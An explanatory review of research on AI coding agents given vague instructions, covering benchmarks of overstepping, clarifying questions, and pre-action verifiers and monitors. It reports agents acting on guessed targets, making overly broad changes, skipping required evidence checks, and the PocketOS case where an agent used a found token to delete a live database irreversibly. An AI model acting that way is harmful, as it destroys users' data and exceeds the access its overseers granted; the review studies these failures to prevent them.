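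The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini, which are both small, and DeepSeek-v4. The results below combine all three models and cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Each row averages over the other two features of the instruction.

| Instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
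| Clearest intent | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest intent | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or live system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

A vague target did by far the most harm. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it without checking that it was the one the user meant. Changing the wrong object is a reasoning error when the target is exact, but it is usually a wrong random guess when the user's phrase fits several objects. Most of the rise from 9.6% to 75.1% therefore probably comes from guessing in the Michigan sense.

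Agents were only a little less likely to act when the target was vague. They acted in 70.9% of runs when it was exact and 59.5% when it was vaguest. Possible damage made almost no difference, as agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones. By the thresholds derived earlier, an agent should need to be much surer of its choice when a mistake can't be undone. But the two cases differed only in wording, so an agent that judged the risk by inspecting the system would have found it the same in both.

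How often agents did something too broad also varied by type of job. It happened in 59.8% of all runs on deployment and traffic control and in 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other seven types. Ji and colleagues explain that most jobs change a single object, such as one branch or one file, while a change to traffic rules or alert settings can affect everything that depends on them.

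### Which gaps agents ask about

The next table shows all runs for each combination of model and surrounding software. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are programs that give a model its tools and basic instructions.

| Software and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Overstepped, % of runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
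| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |

Agents overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract describes the second range as a percentage "of runs", omitting that it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

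DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs while Haiku acted in about 48%. When they acted, the two models overstepped about equally often. A test that rewarded only completed jobs would rank DeepSeek-v4 first.

Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but vaguer intent did not have the same effect. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the branches it sees and ask which one the user means. In their view, a vague intent gives the agent nothing so definite to ask about, and a warning about damage doesn't identify a missing fact. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the vaguer levels of intent also contained more hints of a live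 system, so vagueness was not the only thing that changed.

The surrounding software also changed how often the same model asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex's explicit tool for asking makes that option more obvious, and they recommend providing such a tool.

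The extra questions in Codex did not make this model safer, however. It overstepped in about 32% of runs in both programs. In Codex, it also had fewer safe successes and stopped with a bare plan less often, so some of its questions may have replaced actions that would have been right. An agent needs to ask when it would otherwise guess wrongly, and asking more often doesn't guarantee that.

When an agent took no action in a run, Ji and colleagues used a language model to classify the run by the agent's final message. A person who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 85. The labels measure how often agents asked, but not how well they would have used an answer. The safe-success rates may also be slightly too low, because the script accepts only one correct action per job and another may sometimes have been defensible.

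### The PocketOS deletion

One incident that Ji and colleagues cite happened at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it deleted the storage volume that held the live database.

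In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on behalf of Railway, the company that hosted the data, that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion command. Railway's systems carried out the command immediately, with no way to undo it. A user who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

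PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to manage domain names and had no warning that it could delete data. He also complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens with narrower access but hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

Crane at first believed the backups were gone too and restored a three-month-old copy. Rental businesses had no record of bookings for customers arriving to collect cars. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that Crane confirmed the data's recovery the following Monday. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

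The agent's reason for deleting the volume is much less certain. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It also said that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and should have asked first. If this account is accurate, the agent made a wrong random guess about a fact it could easily have looked up.

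The reply is weak evidence, though. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that invited an admission of fault, and a model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match what produced the action. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes a similar point when it describes the models behind such agents as obsequious. Reasoning the agent wrote before sending the command would be better evidence, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab quotes any.

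Ji and colleagues treat the case as an underspecified instruction, because the instruction did not confine the agent to the staging environment. But Crane complains that nobody had asked for a deletion at all. No user can list everything an agent should leave alone, so a more precise request might not have helped.

The agent's reply also quoted a written rule never to run destructive or irreversible git commands "unless the user explicitly requests them". Crane says this matches both Cursor's published instructions and the project's own rules. This rule about when to ask was underspecified too. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so read literally, the rule did not cover a storage volume. The agent's reply treated the deletion as a worse case of the same thing, but the agent wrote it after deleting the volume.

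### How much asking recovers

Newer models can do much better when the task lets them ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It questions a simulated client, who knows the full requirements but answers only what the agent asks. When the agent decides it knows enough, it builds the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every test.

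GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, 67 of the 100, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest of the nine models, with 39. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

Li, Wang and colleagues also gave two of the cheaper models the same tasks with different access to the client.

| Tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
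|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions beforehand closed more than half of the performance gap between incomplete and complete requests. The first row understates what the models could do, because one wrong detail fails the whole task and some details, such as the exact output format, are nearly impossible to guess. Without asking anything, the models met more than a third of the individual requirements.

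The agents had no limit on questions but stopped asking too soon. When they stopped, the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents could infer some of the rest from the project files, but with the full requirements, the two cheaper models would have passed 26 and 32 more tasks.

Agents also made reasoning errors after the client had answered their questions. Before coding began, the researchers questioned a separate copy of each agent about the requirements. Even where the client had fully explained a requirement, 2.8–6.4% of the copies' answers were wrong, and others were incomplete. Some agents also explained a requirement correctly and then wrote code that broke it. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly said that a program should reject malformed data, but its code turned one kind of malformed input into a valid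 empty list.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions with 480 projects in 12 programming languages. Asking questions recovered only part of the performance that agents lost when the request was vague, and agents that learned more of the hidden requirements did not always build software that passed more tests.

SWE-Clar probably makes agents look better than they are, for two reasons. Its prompt tells them to ask about anything missing, so unlike UnderSpecBench, it tests only how well they ask and not whether they ask at all. A second model also checks the client's replies before the agent sees them, which seldom happens with real clients. That model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and nearly half of those went from wrong to right.

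### Vague words and scattered questions

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, studied the clarifying questions that agents ask. They took 750 short programming problems and made three vague versions of each. One omits the goal, one omits technical conditions, such as a list's sort order, and one replaces a precise term with a loose one such as "clean up". The simulated user follows a fixed script, and the prompt encourages the agent to ask questions.

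GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the problems after clarification, but only 8.9% when it had to guess and write code from the vague versions. It did worst with loose terms, solving 6.7%, compared with 9.8% for missing goals and 10.4% for missing conditions. These are 11, 16 and 17 problems out of 164, so the differences could be chance, but most of the other models also did worst with loose terms. This makes sense, because an agent can notice that a sorting order is missing, while "clean up" looks like a complete instruction until someone considers what else it could mean.

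Eleven coding models and agents, all from 2025 or earlier, differed widely in how much they found out and how quickly. One of the measures is the average turn in the conversation at which the agent obtained each missing condition. On its own, this flatters an agent that asks one easy question and gives up, so Li, Wu and Chang combine speed and completeness in a single score:

score = (1/*n*) Σ 1/log₂(*t* + 1)

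where *n* is the number of missing conditions and the sum runs over those the agent obtained, each at turn *t*. A condition obtained in the first turn counts 1, in the second 0.63 and in the third 0.5. One the agent never obtained counts nothing.

| Model | Missing conditions obtained | Average turn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
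| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 | 0.28 |

GPT-5-Coder tended to ask its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and then ask about the sorting order. Having to return to the conversation three times burdens a user beyond the time spent typing three answers. But the score doesn't account for message length, so an agent could do well by sending a long questionnaire every time.

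### When the user doesn't know either

Asking the user a question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. Liu, Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of such cases. In one, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that many of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the user said will charge customers twice. The user hasn't thought of this, but the agent can work it out from the logs.

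Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements. The first instruction covers at most two of them, and the agent can discover the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments. Agents did far worse when they had to discover requirements themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.1% of the tasks on its first submission when the instruction listed every requirement, and 10.9% when it didn't. For each of the eight strongest models, the completion rate fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points.

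The prompt affected results, but less than the missing requirements did. The same eight models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when prompted to treat it as the complete specification. Writing a plan first did not raise the share of tasks completed for any of the three models tested.

Most of the 100 failed attempts that Liu, Liu and colleagues examined did not come from guessing at a missing fact. In 25, the agent made up a rule even though the project documented a different one. In 21, a test the agent ran had revealed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. Only 5 failed mainly because the agent never ran the experiment that would have answered the question. An agent that looks for information before asking spares the user a question only if it uses what it finds.

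### When in a long task to ask

A question can come too late to be much use, because the agent may already have built a good deal on the wrong assumption. It can also come too early, if the agent would soon have found the answer by itself. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of being right about some detail. Each further minute of work that depends on the detail is worth *w*, and is wasted if the agent is wrong. There is a probability *h* that the answer will turn up during that minute without a question, and a question costs *c*. Waiting another minute then risks (1 − *p*)*w* and saves *hc* on average, so the agent should ask at once if

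(1 − *p*)*w* > *hc*.

If the agent is 80% sure, a minute's work is worth one minute and asking a question takes two, it should ask immediately unless the chance of finding the answer is more than 10% per minute. If the next hour's work doesn't depend on the detail, *w* is zero, so the agent can hold the question and send it together with others.

Conversations between real freelancers and clients roughly fit this pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues found that when requirements emerged after the first request, on average 69% of them had come up by the end of the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so an agent that can ask only at the start will miss some.

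In SWE-Clar, agents did much worse when they could ask questions at any time than when they had to ask first. In principle they should have done at least as well, since they could have asked all their questions at the start. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30 tasks only when it had to ask first, and seven only when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash the numbers were 29 and three. The agents that could ask throughout also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that these agents confused assumptions they had dropped with what the client had since told them. Nobody has tested that explanation, and both models are cheap, so stronger models may handle late answers better.

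For now, this favors having an agent settle the main points before it starts and write down what has changed whenever it asks a question later.

### Assuming instead of asking

Asking takes up the user's time, and frequent requests also lose their effect. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, and say that Anthropic introduced a mode with fewer requests because users were tiring of them. Someone who nearly always clicks "yes" may no longer be reading. A question such as "which of these two databases?" is harder to answer without reading, but users can tire of those too.

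An agent can instead make a reasonable assumption, say clearly what it is, and carry on in a way that is easy to reverse. In the earlier database example with a backup, a right deletion saves 10 minutes, a wrong one costs 10 and a question takes 2. Suppose the agent is 80% sure which database the user means, acts on that, and leaves a note that takes half a minute to read. If the agent is wrong and the user spots it in the note, putting it right takes only 3 minutes, and the agent then deletes the right records. If *d* is the chance that the user spots a wrong assumption, the average value in minutes is

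0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [*d*(10 − 3) − (1 − *d*) × 10] − 0.5.

| What the agent does | Average value in minutes |
|---|---|
| Acts without saying what it assumed | 6.0 |
| States its assumption, user spots half of the mistakes | 7.2 |
| Asks first | 8.0 |
| States its assumption, user spots nine in ten mistakes | 8.6 |

With these numbers, stating an assumption is better than asking a question if the user would catch a wrong assumption about three times in four. The user is more likely to catch it in one line at the top of a reply than in a remark buried in a long report.

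Stating an assumption also helps only if the mistake can be reversed. When Railway deleted volumes immediately by command, Crane could have learned what went wrong from a note saying "I assumed this volume was only used for staging", but the data would still have been gone. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to these deletions, so a user who read the same note now would have time to act on it.

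Earlier tests with incomplete factual questions showed that models don't yet state their assumptions reliably. UnderSpecBench doesn't measure this, since its script marks a wrong target the same way whether or not the agent announced its choice. That scoring is right for an action that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. But when the user can reverse the action in a minute, choosing a target and announcing the choice is a sensible way to work, and the script still counts a wrong choice as a failure.

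## Checks before an action is carried out

The program that carries out an agent's actions can check each one first and hold back those that fail. This can stop some wrong guesses even if the agent wouldn't ask a question or state its assumption. Peng and colleagues built such a check, called a reasoning verifier. It made their agents far more successful, but it reduced wrong guesses less reliably than it reduced reasoning errors.

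### How the Michigan verifier works

On each turn, the model writes four candidate actions instead of one. The verifier applies three tests to them:

1. **Physical rules.** It rejects impossible moves, such as putting an object in a corner the agent can't reach.
2. **Messages.** It rejects useless communication, such as repeating a clue or asking about an object that is already in place.
3. **Clues.** It combines the agent's clues into a graph of everything they imply, and rejects placements that contradict the graph.

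The software carries out the first candidate that passes the check. Without the check, writing four candidates would be no better than writing one, because the software would always take the first.

With provide and seek, the verifier raised Llama 3.1's success rate from 58.67% to 89.33%. It helped every model in every setting, by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points. In the larger games with seven or eight objects, it raised Llama 3.1's success rate from 31% to 76% with provide and seek.

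Peng and colleagues also tried two simpler verifiers, one for physical rules and one for messages. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 with written reasoning:

| Setting | No verifier | Physical rules only | Messages only | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek | 58.67% | 65.67% | 65.00% | 89.33% |
| Provide only | 37.00% | 38.67% | 46.00% | 65.33% |
| Seek only | 56.67% | 62.33% | 55.33% | 82.67% |
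| None | 38.33% | 42.67% | – | 54.33% |

In the provide-and-seek setting, the two simple verifiers improved results by 7 and 6 points, while the full verifier improved them by 31. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking moves against the clues. The message check helped most in the provide-only setting, where nearly four in five messages were repeats.

### What happened to guessing

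The next table compares errors without and with the reasoning verifier, using the best variant of Llama 3.1 for each setting. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and step totals.

| Setting | Reasoning errors, % of steps | Reasoning errors, number | Wrong random guesses, % of steps | Wrong random guesses, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek | 28.22 → 14.12 | 1,892 → 687 | 8.64 → 6.12 | 579 → 298 |
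| Provide only | 19.07 → 13.13 | 1,391 → 772 | 4.25 → 4.90 | 310 → 288 |
| Seek only | 27.40 → 17.53 | 1,761 → 875 | 5.76 → 3.57 | 370 → 178 |
| None | 27.35 → 19.31 | 1,452 → 800 | 16.11 → 14.77 | 855 → 612 |

The counts matter because the agents took 19% to 27% fewer steps with the verifier. With provide only, the number of wrong guesses fell by 7%, although their share of steps rose. With provide and seek, the number of wrong guesses fell by almost half and the number of reasoning errors by almost two thirds.

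The verifier probably lets wrong guesses through because a guess about something still undetermined contradicts nothing the agent knows, though Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation. For example, if the clues leave four corners open for the cup, a guess of any of the four is consistent with the graph, so the verifier accepts it. This explanation fits the results for the provide-only and no-communication settings, where reasoning errors fell by about 45% but wrong guesses fell by only 7% and 28%, respectively.

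It doesn't fit seek only, where both kinds of error fell by about half. The verifier can also reduce guessing indirectly, because each correct placement gives both agents information and games that finish sooner leave fewer turns on which to guess. It also blocks guesses that break another rule, such as trying a corner out of reach.

Reasoning errors remained, though they should have disappeared if the verifier's graph was complete and at least one candidate always passed. One possible reason is the low temperature of 0.2, which makes the four candidates similar, so they may all contain the same mistake.

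### Consistency and sufficiency

A check for consistency looks for conflicts between an action and what the agent knows. A check for sufficiency instead requires the action to follow from what the agent knows. If *S* is the set of arrangements that fit the agent's information, then putting an object in a corner is

- consistent if at least one arrangement in *S* has the object there
- sufficiently supported if every arrangement in *S* has the object there.

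The second condition is the same as the placement being deducible. In the example with the bear, the cup and the key, the two checks give different results only before Agent 1 shares its clue:

| What Agent 2 knows | Proposed move | Arrangements that agree | Consistency check | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own two clues | Cup to top left | 1 of 4 | pass | hold |
| Its own two clues | Cup to top right | 1 of 4 | pass | hold |
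| Also that the bear goes top left | Cup to top left | 0 of 1 | reject | reject |
| Also that the bear goes top left | Cup to top right | 1 of 1 | pass | pass |

Suppose Agent 2 has heard nothing yet and is choosing between putting the cup top left, putting it top right, asking about the bear, and passing. The Michigan verifier would let it try the top left, and the environment would reject the move. A sufficiency check would block both placements and let the agent ask about the bear. The sufficiency check would also have stopped the lucky guess in the second row.

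*OntoAct* (2026) describes a check that can make this distinction because it has three possible results: the evidence satisfies a condition, contradicts it or leaves it unknown. A missing reading counts as unknown. A consistency check blocks an action only if a condition is contradicted, while a sufficiency check also blocks it if a condition is unknown.

A strict sufficiency check can also stop an agent from acting. If neither agent can talk or deduce a placement, both will pass until the game runs out of steps. Even when agents can talk, a strict check could make this game longer, because trial and error often takes fewer steps than asking. A more flexible check would allow an action when its chance of being right exceeds the guessing threshold derived earlier.

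Checks on customer-service agents show a similar weakness. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that checked agents' actions against company policy but accepted their claims without requiring a look-up. It approved one agent's payment of a $192 fare difference with a gift card because the agent claimed the card had $200 on it, and another agent's flight booking because the agent claimed the flight existed on the requested date. The booking system refused both actions.

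*PolicyGuide* (2026) measured how often agents changed a customer's records without a look-up that the policy required, counting only runs that ended successfully. In retail tasks, the share of such changes was 47.6% without a verifier and 47.3% with PolicyGuard. In airline tasks, it was 25.4% without a verifier and 32.5% with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuide's method, which guides the agent through the whole workflow, reduced the share to 34.7% in retail tasks and 15.6% in airline tasks.

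### Holding an action until the evidence is in

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, define sufficient support for actions outside puzzles. Each action *a* has a list of requirements *R*(*a*), and

*a* is supported ⇔ every requirement in *R*(*a*) is established before *a*.

For example, before an agent refunds a duplicate charge, it must establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and how much it was for. Reading the same amount from another charge does not establish the amount of this one. If the agent skips any of these checks, it acts without enough evidence, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

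Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and surrounding software. In tasks that required a single action, the agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they acted. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did so in 38.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex in 45.8%. When agents gathered all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations completed the task at least 93% of the time. A check that made agents wait until the evidence was complete could therefore prevent many failures.

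Agents don't reliably stop when evidence is missing. In a test of 43 tasks, each with one decisive record made unavailable, three agents still acted in 66 runs, about half of the total. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. Warning agents that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe made no clear difference.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, built a check that enforces the wait. Their program, ECLoop, works as follows:

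1. A language model reads the reported software problem and lists what the agent should see before it edits code or submits a fix. One item might be to inspect the functions that call the one it wants to change.
2. An ordinary program links each item to particular parts of the code and drops any it cannot check.
3. As the agent works, the program reads the log and marks off what the agent has seen.
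4. If the agent proposes an edit while a relevant item is still open, the program holds the edit and shows the agent what is missing.

ECLoop always allows searching and reading. After it has held the same edit or submission three times, ECLoop lets it through and records what evidence was missing, so an impossible requirement cannot block the agent forever.

On 500 real software problems, ECLoop raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 56.2% to 68.0% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6%. It also reduced the text the models processed by 12.1% and 6.2%, respectively, because agents spent less effort on unsupported changes. When the models instead reviewed and revised their finished fixes, both success rates fell slightly.

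Holding the model's edits helped, and so did showing it the missing items. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system, 58 when the program showed it the missing items but did not hold its edits, and 63 when the program held its edits but did not show it the running list of missing items.

ECLoop tests only whether the agent has seen the evidence on the list. The agent may still misunderstand it, and the list may leave out the deciding fact. The same model writes the list and does the work, so it may overlook the same thing twice. Xu and colleagues note that a vague problem report produces a weaker list, so the check is less reliable for the underspecified instructions that lead to many guesses.

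### Resetting a game when the model seems unsure

A monitor can also look for signs of uncertainty in the model itself. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested this in a detective game called WhoDunitEnv. In one version, every agent sees descriptions of 20 suspects, and each knows different facts about the culprit. On its turn, an agent can share a fact, accuse a suspect or skip. Any accusation ends the game, so one agent that guesses too early can lose it for everyone.

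In the other version, one agent has the culprit's description and the other has descriptions of ten suspects. Only the first agent can accuse a suspect.

When an agent writes a suspect's number in its reasoning or chosen action, the monitor measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It mainly uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty used for Battleship. The monitor combines these measures with the number of turns so far to estimate the chance of success. If the estimate is too low, the software restarts the game.

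The table compares no reset, one reset at a random time and one reset triggered by the monitor. The figures are averages over the published runs, and those for wrong accusations are calculated from the published scores.

| Who can accuse, model | Success, no reset | Success, random reset | Success, monitor | Games with a wrong accusation, no reset → monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent, GPT-4o | 67.2% | 67.4% | 71.3% | 33% → 29% |
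| Any agent, Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4% | 60.0% | 63.5% | 37% → 32% |
| Any agent, Qwen2.5 72B | 61.5% | 64.2% | 66.1% | 38% → 33% |
| One agent, GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 38% → 31% |
| One agent, Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 18% → 20% |
| One agent, Qwen2.5 72B | 59.9% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 17% → 16% |

The monitor raised success rates by 4 to 11 points. When any agent could accuse, the gain came mostly from fewer wrong accusations. When only one could, Llama and Qwen gained mainly because fewer games ran out of turns without an accusation, so their higher success rates are weak evidence about guessing. The published scores also don't separate accusations made without enough facts from those based on a misreading of the facts.

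Barbi and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the monitor flagged Llama in the version with one accuser. They found that an agent had passed on false information in 48% of the cases, and they found nothing wrong in 24%. In other cases, agents repeated questions or lost track of their role. The monitor detects several kinds of problems, but it can miss an agent that makes a confident accusation without enough evidence.

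### How much comes from trying again

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for the effect of interrupting an agent:

change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the share of runs that would have failed, *r* is the share of those that the interruption rescues, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins.

For a complete restart, suppose every game has the same chance *s* of success. If the monitor restarts a share *g* of the games that would have failed and a share *f* of those that would have succeeded, the formula becomes

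change in success = *s*(1 − *s*)(*g* − *f*).

If restarts are unrelated to how the game would have ended, *g* equals *f* and restarting does not raise the success rate. With a success rate of 60%, a perfect monitor would raise it by 24 percentage points. Qwen's gain of about 10 points with one accuser corresponds to a difference of about 0.43 between *g* and *f*.

Random resets still helped a little, probably because they could happen on any turn and so were more likely in long games, including those that would have run out of turns. With one accuser, they raised the success rate by only 1 to 3 points, compared with 6 to 11 for the monitor. When any agent could accuse, they produced about half of the monitor's gain for Llama and more than half for Qwen. These shares are rough because success rates varied by several points between runs.

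Other tests with Qwen and one accuser support the same conclusion. The monitor that had performed worst in development reached 62.0%, about the same as random resets. Resetting only the step of the agent that triggered the alarm reached 56.6%, below the 59.8% reached with no intervention.

Barbi and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a monitor that uses only the number of turns. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that step count alone predicted failure in customer-service tasks with an AUROC of 0.716, where 0.5 is chance. Every monitor that Barbi and colleagues trained used the turn count, so their results don't show how much the uncertainty measures added beyond it.

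Restarting also helps less if the flagged tasks are harder than average. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found that programs that predict failure from a coding agent's log had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. Once they accounted for the task's difficulty and the model's ability, using the logs did not measurably improve prediction. They cite a system whose restarts raised success by 0.2 points. Stopping a run that is likely to fail can still save money. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a restart system that cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4%.

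Interrupting an agent midway can do much more harm than restarting it. Vasudev and colleagues used a program that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, and then either undid the agent's last action or warned it. On one set of factual questions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to at best 38.5%. In a household simulation where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, the interruptions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. These rates imply a net gain of about 4.5 points, because there were so few successes to ruin. The best gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

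### What these checks depend on

The Michigan reasoning verifier needs rules that a programmer can write out completely. Peng and colleagues describe it as the least portable of their three verifiers, because a new task would need its own method for combining facts. Checks on physical rules and repeated messages are easier to adapt, but they helped much less. With ECLoop, people don't have to write every requirement by hand, but it still needs programs that check a log for whether an agent has seen a particular piece of code.

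An uncertainty monitor needs the model's output probabilities, which the company that runs the model may not provide in full. Barbi and colleagues used only the probabilities of the ten most likely words at each point so that they could include GPT-4o. They also needed records of finished games, including failures, to train the monitor. Such records are hard to collect where failures do damage.

Restarting works only if the agent has done nothing permanent. When Barbi and colleagues tested their method in a fishing game, they could rerun the last discussion but could not put back fish that agents had already caught. With one Qwen model, the fish stock survived in 55% of games, up from 35%, but with only 20 games, the difference could be due to chance.

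The Michigan verifier also relies on mistakes being reversible. In the PocketOS incident, the deletion took effect at once. A sufficiency check could have held the command until the agent had established that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, but someone would have had to include that requirement beforehand.
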